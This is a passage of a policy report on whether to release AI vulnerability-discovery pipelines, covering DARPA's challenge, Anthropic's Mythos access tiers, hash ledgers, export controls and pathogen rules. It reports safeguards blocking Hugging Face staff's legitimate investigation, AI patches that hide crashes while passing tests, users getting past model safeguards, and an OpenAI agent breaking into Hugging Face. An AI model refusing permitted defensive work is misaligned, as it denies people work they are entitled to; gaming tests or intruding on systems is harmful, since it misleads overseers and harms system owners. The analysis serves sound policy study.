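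The original teams had more success. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, by the end of a follow-up programme in March 2026. DARPA had offered prizes for this work. Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to take part. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators did not see how the systems would work with their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others could not get permission.

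Most of the benefit recorded so far therefore comes from the people who built the pipelines, who could have run them without publishing anything. That may change as the systems become easier to install. But attackers faced the same obstacles, so the lack of any well-known misuse is weak evidence of what will happen once anyone can run these systems.

*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Cen Zhang, Younggi Park and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the finalists' systems added to tools that were already public. Under laboratory conditions, ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The finalists' systems found another 22, mostly because language models could work out what kind of input would reach the faulty code. Attackers with enough computing power could therefore already have found about half of the flaws using free tools.

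### Fixes that only look right

The scores made the patches look more reliable than they were. In a laboratory test outside the competition, Cen Zhang and colleagues gave two AI agents a proof of each planted flaw and asked for a fix. Two people checked every patch that passed the automatic tests and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code, a general coding agent, and 26 of 57 from a specialised agent that was also part of the winning team's system. Some patches hid the crash without removing its cause, and one made an image program draw the wrong colours at the edges. The top two teams' systems did better in the competition, where about 84% and 79% of their patches were correct, but only 32% and 23% were correct for two others.

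An exploit is easier to verify than a patch, a difference left out when attackers and defenders are described as being in a race. An attacker can test an exploit by running it, and if it works, no further testing is needed. But a patch can pass every available test and still leave the system open to attack or break something users need.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI agents attack software with how well they repair it. The team used five software environments, four with flaws that it had investigated and one that it had constructed. None of the flaws had a public description or fix, so the agents could not look up the answers. Agents scored higher at repair in two environments and higher at attack in the other three. However, the two tasks were marked differently, so the size of each difference means little.

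Heldt and colleagues also tested three systems on 209 flaws that were already public:

| System | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |

The first two systems both use the OpenCode harness and differ only in the model. Switching to GPT-5.5 added 40 successful attacks but only three successful repairs. If that pattern is common, a published pipeline will increasingly favour attackers as users put better models into it. One pair of models isn't enough to establish a trend, but the result fits the panel's guess that exploit writing has improved faster than patching.

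In the study's repeated contests, the defender changed the code and the attacker then responded. Attackers won 115 of 117 rounds, but a round also counted as an attacker win if the defender's patch failed to build or broke the program. The attacker could read each patch, and the rounds built on one another, so they are not 117 independent trials. Heldt and colleagues examined only five rounds in detail and warn against treating every defender loss as a patch that an attacker got around.

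In 92 of 524 checks made after a defender had stopped the original exploit, at least one other exploit still worked. Some of these checks took place before the defender had finished working. Even so, a maintainer who tests a patch only against the reported exploit may miss a related one. Publishing or privately sharing a pipeline could help, because the maintainer could use it to attack the patch before releasing it.

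Telling agents where in the code to look raised their repair scores in three of the five environments and made no difference in the other two. This is mild evidence that a good private report helps a defender both notice a flaw and fix it.

### From a find to an installed fix

A flaw that a pipeline finds protects nobody until a maintainer accepts a fix and users install it. Most published results stop well before that point:

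| Effort | Flaws found or reported | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA final, planted flaws | 54 | 43 patched by the systems |
| DARPA final, real flaws | 18 | 11 patches written |
| FuzzingBrain, after the final | 62 | 36 patched by the projects |
| Patch the Planet, first week | Hundreds | 64 proposed code changes |
| Anthropic's open-source reports, to November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 known patches |
| Firefox, with Mythos Preview | 271 | 271 in one release |

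The rows measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other. Even the number of real flaws in DARPA's final is uncertain, since Cen Zhang and colleagues counted 25, with 12 patched. None of the rows shows how many users installed a fix.

FuzzingBrain, which came fourth in the final, reports that maintainers had confirmed 43 of its 62 later finds. OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started a programme called Patch the Planet in June 2026. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) says that its engineers covered 19 projects in the first week and that many more bugs were still in private disclosure. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that discovery alone does not protect users and that maintainers face more reports with the same resources. Security engineers therefore review the findings before maintainers see them.

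Firefox is the clearest success for defenders. Landolt and colleagues note that Mozilla fixed these flaws before the public could use Mythos Preview. But Mozilla had paid engineers, control of its own code and automatic updates, which a public pipeline would not give another project. Mozilla also had the model before attackers did, so its success is evidence for giving defenders early access, but little evidence about releasing a pipeline to everyone at once.

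curl shows what happens when the number of reports grows faster than the number of people who can deal with them. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg ended the project's paid bug bounty, which had attracted a stream of worthless reports written with AI. Good reports later became much more common. Ending the bounty may have helped by removing the reward for careless submissions, but AI models also improved during those months, and nobody has separated the two effects.

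Better reports help curl's users, because the maintainers can fix flaws they would otherwise have missed. They also take longer to handle than nonsense reports, since somebody has to write, test and ship each fix. For a project in curl's position, another public flaw-finder mostly adds to the queue, while attackers can use whatever it finds immediately. A pipeline that also produced correct, well-tested patches would help curl much more, as would a few more maintainers.

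## What lies between full release and secrecy?

A team can also release part of its work, delay its release, or let people use it without giving them a copy. AI developers began trying these compromises with language models in 2019, before the models could find many software flaws. In 2026 Anthropic applied most of them to one model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the eight months since give some idea of how well they work.

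### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four stages between February and November 2019, starting with the research paper and the smallest version, then releasing a larger version at each later stage. It withheld the training code and data, but the paper explained the method well enough for two students to replicate the model. OpenAI therefore treated the trained model as the dangerous part, because anyone who had it could cheaply produce convincing false text.

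The delay gave outside researchers time to test the model, and OpenAI summarised their results in November. Readers gave text from the largest version an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next-largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Detection software caught about 95% of the largest version's text, a rate OpenAI thought too low to rely on alone. But OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, so it released the largest version.

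The small difference in credibility was a sensible reason to go ahead with the release, but nine months of waiting had produced no defence comparable to a patch. Staging a release gives people time to learn about a hazard, but it reduces the hazard only if somebody uses that time to build a defence.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and universities, focused more on research papers. In 2021 it made six recommendations. It asked researchers to disclose more about their work and discuss its possible harms. It asked research managers to review those harms early and praise people who point them out, and conferences to consider harms in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers. The recommendations are based on the idea that a method can be dangerous before anyone has built a product with it, but they don't specify which part of its work a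 team should withhold.

Toby Shevlane, who also co-wrote the framework on offence and defence, made the case for structured access in 2022. Happe and colleagues describe him as arguing that developers should offer dangerous capabilities through an interface where they can monitor, log and restrict use, rather than distribute them openly. Open distribution is dangerous because someone with a copy can remove its safeguards and use it unobserved, and the developer can't take it back.

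A discovery pipeline raises all of these worries because it contains a model and a method, and its outputs can be dangerous until somebody fixes the flaws they exploit. Anthropic treated the model, the method and the outputs quite differently.

### What Anthropic published about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 launch partners in its programme, Project Glasswing, and to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic named the partners, which include Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also promised up to $100 million of free use.

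The company was much more open about the harness. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe it in a few paragraphs of *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They ran Claude Code in an isolated environment with a short instruction to look for a flaw. The model first ranked each program's files so the agents could start with the most promising ones, and a final agent filtered out unimportant findings. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000.

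A competent programmer could rebuild most of this from the description. Publishing it makes sense if nearly all the danger comes from the model, and Carlini and colleagues have some evidence for that. The older Opus 4.6 had turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. (The test left out some of the browser's usual defences.)

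In May 2026 Anthropic offered qualifying customers, on request, the fuller harness that it and its partners had been using. The same day, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) announced in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that anyone could download the harness and dataset for a test called SCONE-bench. The test has a model look for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and try to steal the money in a simulation. Anthropic published this harness but withheld Mythos Preview, the model that did best with it, taking a simulated $35 million.

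Carlini and colleagues were most careful with the flaws themselves. They write that over 99% of those they had found were still unpatched, so they could not responsibly give details. They explained several patched flaws at length, including how some of the exploits worked, and described others only in general terms. They published cryptographic hashes for some of the flaws they kept secret.

### Proving possession without disclosure

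A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a document. The same document always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to write a second document with the same string. A company can therefore publish the hash of a secret report today and the report itself after the patch. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the company has not changed the report in between.

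Carlini and colleagues published 15 of these hashes in April, for reports and exploits concerning web browsers, the Linux kernel, a phone's lock screen and other targets. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They acknowledged that a hash proves nothing about a document's contents, and that the document might even be empty. The hashes prevent Anthropic from making up findings later and backdating them to April, but readers in April still had to trust Anthropic that the findings were real.

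Anthropic has since turned this into a public ledger, which listed 7,349 hashes by 2 November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hash covers a full report, including the project, the location of the flaw, the severity ratings and a hash of the code that demonstrates the flaw. Outsiders see only the hash and a date until Anthropic sends the report to the maintainer. The severity ratings then appear, and the project's name is added when the disclosure period ends. Anthropic never removes a hash, even if it later withdraws the finding.

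This is better than 15 selected hashes, because Anthropic can't quietly drop findings that turn out badly. But when it withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders learn of the withdrawal but not what was wrong. The dates are also weaker evidence than they look, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared on the ledger. Only someone who saved a copy of the ledger at the time can show that a hash already existed then.

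### How access widened

Since April, Anthropic has relaxed most of its original restrictions. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that in May Anthropic began letting partners share their findings with other security teams, regulators, maintainers and the press, under the usual disclosure norms.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, each of which had to meet security requirements before joining. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

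The larger change came the following week, when Anthropic announced Fable 5, a publicly available model of the same class with safeguards that block dual-use security work. By late November, Anthropic had moved on to Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the two are the same underlying model. Anthropic therefore no longer withholds the model itself from the public, only its use without certain safeguards. Protection now depends on those safeguards working, and Happe and colleagues note that users have got past model providers' protections before.

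Anthropic also shares results with people who cannot use Mythos directly. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model. A customer who receives only a patch can't ask for an exploit. In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for vetted security teams and moved the existing Glasswing members into one of them.

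Patching has improved more slowly than access. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software and knew of patches for 97, or 6%. By November the share had risen to about 12%, but Anthropic had reported so many more flaws that the number with no known patch had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

### Could outsiders check the claims?

The best-known criticism of the April announcement is *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), an essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie. They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but complained that the public had seen only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". Anthropic had reported that contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of 198 findings, but had not reported how often the model raised false alarms.

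The case for withholding a model is weaker if it produces thousands of false alarms, because an attacker still needs expertise to find the real flaws, which makes the model less dangerous in unskilled hands. Schneier and Lie add that the security company Aisle had replicated many of the published examples with smaller public models. That would suggest the restrictions protected people less than Anthropic claimed, although a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced it.

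Anthropic gave a partial answer in May. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated as high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were high or critical. By November the outside firms had checked 6,376 findings of all severities and judged 94.2% of them real.

These figures are good, but they don't settle the question. Anthropic engaged the firms, which had reviewed only about one in six of the model's 37,966 findings, giving priority to the more serious ones. Their count of real flaws includes some that others had already reported and some that maintainers don't intend to fix. The curl project applied its own stricter standard and accepted few of the vulnerabilities it received from Anthropic's scanner. An attacker would have to sort through the unfiltered output, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many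 false alarms it contains.

The ledger has let outsiders catch some discrepancies. In June, VulnCheck noticed that the ledger showed 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had claimed 88 public advisories. The ledger also lacked the only flaw from the April research for which VulnCheck had found a catalogue number. There may be an innocent explanation, since Anthropic lists an advisory only after the disclosure period ends, and the ledger included the missing flaw by November. That month, Anthropic also lowered three of its totals because many of its reported findings were duplicates of one another.

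Outside researchers have more thoroughly checked the model's ability to write exploits. In ExploitBench, a test by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, models try to write exploits for 41 patched flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. A program scores each attempt. Anthropic ran its own models and gave the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the flaws, while no other model did so on any of them with the same harness.

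Lee and Brumley could therefore confirm a central claim without Anthropic publishing the model or any unpatched flaws. But they did not check whether the thousands of secret findings were real, and they relied on Anthropic to run the trials honestly.

### Who gets to go first?

Schneier and Lie also object that a private company decided by itself which infrastructure would be defended first. Language models work best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects, and the makers of such software got early access. The software in medical devices and industrial control systems is less like that data. But an attacker who knows one of these fields could supply the expertise the models lack, so Schneier and Lie want access for specialists who could do the same for defenders.

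Selection also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that success in the security business used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. Happe and colleagues are concerned that defenders in Europe and poorer countries depend on decisions made elsewhere, because American and Chinese organisations make most of the leading models.

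Safeguards may block legitimate work even by defenders with access. After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate. Happe and colleagues report that Opus's security safeguards blocked this, so the staff used an open-weight model instead.

Anthropic has answered some of these complaints. Its June expansion added power, water and healthcare organisations, and it says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. It has also suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work. Until one exists, Anthropic largely decides who gets access. Happe and colleagues note that the US government opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos. The government later temporarily suspended access to Mythos 5 and Fable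 5 under export controls.

Fairness is a strong reason to change who decides on access and how they decide, but a weaker reason to give everyone access at once. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, all Firefox users benefit, including those in countries with no Glasswing partner. Users of software that no partner maintains lose most, since they may face the same attacks later without having had a head start. Happe and colleagues worry about gatekeepers and generally favour open-weight models for defence, yet they recommend keeping models with offensive capabilities closed and checking users' identities.

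### Five options compared

The table applies these lessons to discovery pipelines in general.

| Option | Hazard it reduces | Cost to reproducibility | Who decides | What happens if a copy leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Attacks on flaws that defenders could fix first | Nobody can repeat the work until the date | The team | The head start ends early |
| Release to vetted users | Misuse by people who would fail the checks | Only approved groups can repeat the work | Whoever does the vetting | Attackers can keep it permanently |
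| Hosted use without a copy | Unobserved misuse and removal of safeguards | Outsiders can run it but not inspect it | The host, who can refuse any request | The host loses control of that version |
| Harness without seed library or exploits | Use of specialised knowledge and ready-made attacks | Others can repeat the method but not the exact results | The team | Exploits lose value after patching, but a seed library may not |
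| Independent reviewers who see everything | None directly, but it makes secrecy less costly | The public has to trust the reviewers | Whoever appoints them | As bad as full release |

**Delayed release** is the simplest option, but the delay is easily wasted. OpenAI's delay with GPT-2 mostly gave researchers time to study the model, whereas Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview to fix flaws. Unless someone runs the pipeline for defenders during the delay, releasing it in six months will be about as dangerous as releasing it today, except to the extent that attackers have caught up by then.

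**Release to vetted users** gives more people a chance to repeat the work, but each of them could lose or share the copy. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it during the period that matters, independently of the others. The figure is invented, but it shows how quickly the risk grows. With *k* recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>.

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak is 3% for three recipients, 39% for 50 and 87% for 200. Vetting can lower the 1%, but it has to improve a great deal to make up for a longer list. Sorting the material by hazard, as the biologists who tested DNA screening software did, also helps because most applicants then never receive the most dangerous part.

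**Hosted use** avoids that problem because users never hold a copy. Its access controls were tested early. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report, published two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that a handful of people in a private online chat got into the model on the day of the announcement, partly because one of them worked for a contractor. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that they had used it regularly since, though reportedly not for cybersecurity, and that Anthropic was investigating access through an outside supplier.

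The incident shows that vetting an organisation does not vet everyone who can reach its systems. But the reports describe people using the model, not taking a copy of it. A host that notices misuse can cancel the login, whereas it cannot recall a leaked copy of the model.

Hosting can make earlier experiments impossible to repeat exactly, because the host may replace the model or change its safeguards. The host can also see what its users do. Anthropic by default keeps data from the use of Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse, which some companies will dislike when the data concerns flaws in their own products.

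Giving users only the finished results is safer still, but a detailed report of an unpatched flaw could itself help an attacker, so such a service should send reports only to people responsible for the code. Having a copy of a company's private code is some evidence that a user is responsible for it, but this test doesn't work for open-source software, because anyone can download the code and claim to maintain it.

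**Releasing the harness alone** protects people only if the withheld parts are hard to replace. *Claudini*'s library was important but consisted of public methods, and people could probably use MobileCybench's published harness to find many of the withheld exploits again. This option works best for a system like ChainAgent, whose specialised knowledge is harder to assemble.

**Independent review** lets a team keep more secret without asking the public to rely on its word alone, though it does not stop any attack. The reviewers need to run the pipeline themselves and see its failures as well as its successes. This goes further than the transcript checks in ExploitBench. Someone outside the team should appoint the reviewers. Two or three are enough, so the risk of a leak stays small.

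### What the team with 20 flaws could do

The university team can use different options for different parts of its work. It should report all 20 flaws to the maintainers immediately and publish a hash of each report, adding a long random string to the report before hashing it so that nobody can test guesses about a short report against the hash. This takes almost no effort, and when the reports come out, readers can use the hashes to check that the team did not add or rewrite any of them later.

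The team could then ask the conference to appoint two reviewers to read all 20 reports and run the pipeline on a few programs. If the reviewers confirmed the results, the team could publish the paper before the maintainers have finished, without naming the affected programs. USENIX Security's rules already allow authors to explain why they are withholding material, but the rules do not provide for such reviewers.

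What to do with the harness depends on how much it adds. Suppose an ordinary coding agent using the same model finds 16 of the 20 flaws. Attackers without the pipeline could then find most of what it finds, so publishing the harness adds little risk once the maintainers have fixed the flaws or the deadline has passed. If the agent finds only four, the pipeline adds a lot, and the team should rerun the search without the seed library to see which part is responsible. If the search then finds far fewer flaws, the team could publish the harness and withhold the library.

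Other maintainers would still want the full pipeline. The team could offer to scan their projects and send the results only to each project's listed security contact, whoever asked for the scan. An attacker who requested a scan would learn nothing, and the maintainer would get a free report. A small team could not do this for long, because someone has to pay for the model and weed out false alarms. An organisation such as OpenSSF, which already hosts one of the systems from DARPA's competition, would be a better permanent host.

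This also gives the team a reason to set a date for releasing the rest. Open-weight models need six or seven months to catch up with closed ones. If the pipeline's strength comes mainly from a closed model, withholding the pipeline for much longer than that would keep it from honest maintainers while attackers used something similar. If the strength comes from the library, a longer delay may be worthwhile, provided the scans continue.

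The team should also decide in advance what it will do if a copy of the pipeline leaks. If ten of the flaws are still unpatched when that happens, the team should warn those ten maintainers the same day, because strangers can now find the flaws too. It should also offer the full pipeline to the maintainers of other software the pipeline can analyse before the planned date, because continued secrecy mainly hinders defenders once attackers have a copy.

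## Do laws treat pipelines and artifacts differently?

So far, the university team with 20 flaws has had to follow only its own judgement and conference ethics rules, but governments also restrict some of this material. Export law distinguishes attack tools from exploits, much as this report distinguishes pipelines from artifacts, and restricts the tools. American rules on dangerous pathogens now do nearly the reverse.

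### The controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among several dozen countries, including the United States and most EU members, to control exports of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. Members agree on changes to common control lists by consensus, then write them into their own laws. In 2013 they added tools for working with "intrusion software" to the lists (Federal Register, 2015). The idea came from France and the United Kingdom, according to Learn Export Compliance, a training site for exporters. Campaigners had warned that repressive governments were using such software to eavesdrop on dissidents and reporters.

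By definition, intrusion software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or alter data, or change how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside. Many working exploits would meet both conditions, but code that merely crashes a program would not.

However, the members defined intrusion software without controlling it. As the legal site Just Security points out, the controls apply to other software built to work with it. Slides from the Wassenaar Arrangement list three entries in their later wording:

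- Systems for "the generation, command and control or delivery" of intrusion software.
- Software for the same purposes.
- "Technology", meaning technical know-how, for developing intrusion software.

Under the export-control entries added in 2013, intrusion software that infects a phone needs no licence, but the system used to send and control it does. Happe and colleagues say the change classifies intrusion software itself as a controlled item, which overstates what the entries cover.

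The US export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), confirms the narrower reading. Its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explain that these controls do not cover ready-to-run exploits, even unpublished ones, or information about the discovery of a flaw. (Separate arms rules may cover military exploits.) The controls do cover unpublished know-how for developing exploits, so a researcher could send a finished exploit abroad without a licence but might need one to explain to a foreign colleague how to build it.

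### Which parts of a pipeline are covered?

The important word in the controls for discovery pipelines is "generation". A system that only searches code and lists suspected flaws generates no intrusion software, so the controls probably don't cover it. An agent that also writes exploits that can defeat a device's protections fits the wording much better. But the countries that proposed the controls had spyware sellers in mind, and an export office might not apply the word to an AI agent that writes exploits for research.

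The law would also treat the four parts of a pipeline differently. A general-purpose language model is not "specially designed" for intrusion, but a harness built to produce exploits might be, as might a scorer built only for that harness. In the seed library, finished exploits would be exempt, while unpublished notes on how to develop new ones could need a licence. The law therefore comes close to regulating the pipeline and exempting the artifact, but only for pipelines that write exploits, and mainly by covering the harness.

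### Objections and the 2017 changes

The first version of the text was broader. It covered software for the "operation" of intrusion software or for "communication with" it, which could describe a lot of ordinary security equipment. BIS proposed a US rule based on it in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) summarises the main complaints. Many commenters thought the entries covered more than their drafters intended and would require licences for much legitimate security work. Many also warned that the control on know-how could cripple research.

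The last complaint was the most serious for people who report flaws, because a useful report often explains how an attack works, and the person who can fix the flaw may live in another country. Happe and colleagues add that the controls hindered international bug bounties. Access Now, a digital rights group, called the controls controversial and poorly understood, partly because the definition of intrusion software is separate from the entries that use it.

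The United States dropped the proposal and renegotiated with the other members. In December 2017 the members published changes that replaced the broad wording with "command and control", exempted products limited to basic software updates, and exempted know-how exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyber incident. The disclosure exemption covers reporting a flaw to people responsible for getting it fixed, or analysing it with them, but it doesn't cover sharing for general research.

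BIS wrote the revised controls into a US rule in October 2021. The rule includes a licence exception that lets exporters send controlled tools to most destinations, but not to embargoed countries, most government users in a longer list of countries, or many private users in countries such as China. The exception also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

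### Publishing to everyone needs no licence

The largest gap in the US export rules is for published material. The rules don't cover software and know-how that anyone can obtain, so a team can post a pipeline on a public website without a licence, even if sending the same files privately would require one.

Suppose the university team is in the United States and its pipeline counts as a controlled tool. The 2021 rule would treat its options roughly as follows:

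| What the team does | Does it need an export licence? |
|---|---|
| Publishes the pipeline and all its exploits | No |
| Sends a foreign maintainer an exploit and an explanation, so that the maintainer can fix the flaw | No |
| Privately gives the pipeline to a Chinese software company to find and fix flaws in its own product | Usually not |
| Privately gives the pipeline to a Chinese security company that wants to repeat the experiment | Usually yes |
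| Gives the unpublished pipeline to a Chinese government agency | Yes |
| Runs the pipeline on a server in the United States for a foreign client | No, according to the 2022 FAQs |

The rule suits artifacts and coordinated disclosure fairly well. It has an odd effect on pipelines, because a team may need licences to share its work with a few vetted foreign groups but needs none to release it to everyone. Biologists faced a similar problem in 2012, when export controls helped prevent the private sharing of details from the H5N1 papers.

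There are good reasons for the exemption. Requiring a licence to send someone a file protects nobody if that person can already download it, and requiring permission to publish would restrict research much more than requiring permission to ship a product. But the exemption also means that export law has almost no influence on the decision to release a pipeline openly, which is the decision most likely to put it in criminals' hands.

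### Export controls on a hosted model

In June 2026 the US government used export controls much more aggressively. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government cited national security (DiMolfetta 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. By 1 July the department had allowed Anthropic to restore access (Kelley and DiMolfetta 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

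The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models. The order is also hard to reconcile with BIS's 2022 advice that running a security-testing tool from a US server is not an export. BIS is part of the Commerce Department, so users of hosted security tools can no longer rely much on that advice.

The order affected defenders as well as attackers because it applied to access to the model for any purpose. It could not have worked on a published model. Khawam argues that export controls on published models can work only at the right chokepoints.

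Other American measures in 2026 were related but did not directly address attack-finding agents. In November, BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule could make it harder for some foreign groups to run large searches, but it does not restrict what anyone may publish. In September, after a series of break-ins by AI agents, President Trump defended his hands-off approach to regulating AI. Johnson (2026) reports that his administration's main argument was the risk of falling behind China.

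Happe and colleagues make a more direct proposal, which borrows from the oversight of dual-use biology. Before a new security model is published, review boards at research institutions would judge how it might spread. A model that could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself, for example, would stay in isolated test environments. Happe and colleagues recognise that the analogy is imperfect, because setting up a biology laboratory is expensive while copying an agent costs almost nothing.

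### Pathogen rules before 2025

The rules for biological research have changed a great deal since the H5N1 dispute. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined lists of organisms with lists of experimental outcomes. It applied to federally funded research and divided the research it covered into two categories.

Research fell into Category 1 if it met three conditions. It had to involve a listed pathogen or toxin. Experts had to see a more than trivial chance of one of nine outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. And the institution or funder had to judge that someone could misuse the results, with little or no modification, to do serious harm.

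Category 2 covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic, including ordinary pathogens that an experiment might make capable of causing one. Whether a project fell into this category depended more on the experiment's possible outcomes than on the starting organism. The government department responsible for the funding also had to review these projects.

Category 1 covered only research that involved both a listed organism, which is an artifact, and a listed outcome, which describes what a method might produce. A worrying experiment on an unlisted organism could therefore fall outside it. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis, for instance, was explicitly left off the list. But requiring both kept much routine work out of the system, since a laboratory could study a listed virus without extra review if it did nothing likely to make the virus more dangerous.

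### The 2026 pathogen policy

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. One day earlier, an executive order required the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. The office missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

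The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late. It describes itself as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach, and it can apply to any biological agent. Research counts as dangerous if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, changing which hosts it infects and recreating an extinct one. The government will not fund research that meets this definition. Projects that might meet it go to a new independent review body.

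The policy restricts funding, so it does not directly ban privately funded experiments. Stopping those would take further legislation, according to the policy. It focuses more on experiments than on papers, but its definition of serious consequences can include an information hazard, and a project's safety plan may require researchers to warn a journal before they submit a manuscript. Journals are only advised to consider stricter review.

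The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences treats computational work very differently from laboratory work. It doesn't prohibit developing software, or even using it to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous design in a laboratory. Nextgov/FCW's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a new interagency group will monitor AI in biology, but the policy doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

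The Wassenaar export controls restrict some systems that generate exploits, but not the exploits themselves. The pathogen policy does nearly the opposite. It withholds funding from people who want to make the most dangerous designs that biological design software produces, without restricting the software. The difference makes some sense, because a biological design, unlike an exploit, still has to be built.

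The gap still matters if someone else can build a published design. The month before the policy appeared, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the signers of an open letter asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA. This requirement would regulate the step between a computer's design and a physical organism, regardless of who paid for the research.

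By late 2026 the new system was still being set up. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 days in another, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the guidance and review procedures exist. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the suspension keeps 40 projects on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis. Critics object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

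Some people who wanted stricter rules also worry that the risk-based wording will complicate decisions about what the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes its purpose is to discourage all research on infectious diseases.

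### An open agent under EU law

The EU's dual-use regulation (2021/821) contains the same intrusion-software entries as the Wassenaar list. It also exempts software in the public domain, which means software that anyone may pass on, even if copyright conditions apply. A European team could therefore release an attack-finding agent openly without an export licence. The team might need a licence if it instead gave selected people outside the EU access to a controlled agent's files, because the regulation treats making software available electronically as export.

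The regulation also lets authorities control some unlisted surveillance tools, but only those specially designed to monitor people covertly. An agent that searches source code for flaws normally does not fit that description.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. An agent used only in a university's experiments would probably qualify, but once the university releases it for maintainers and companies to use, it is hard to argue that it serves solely research. A separate exemption covers research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, so it too is little help after release.

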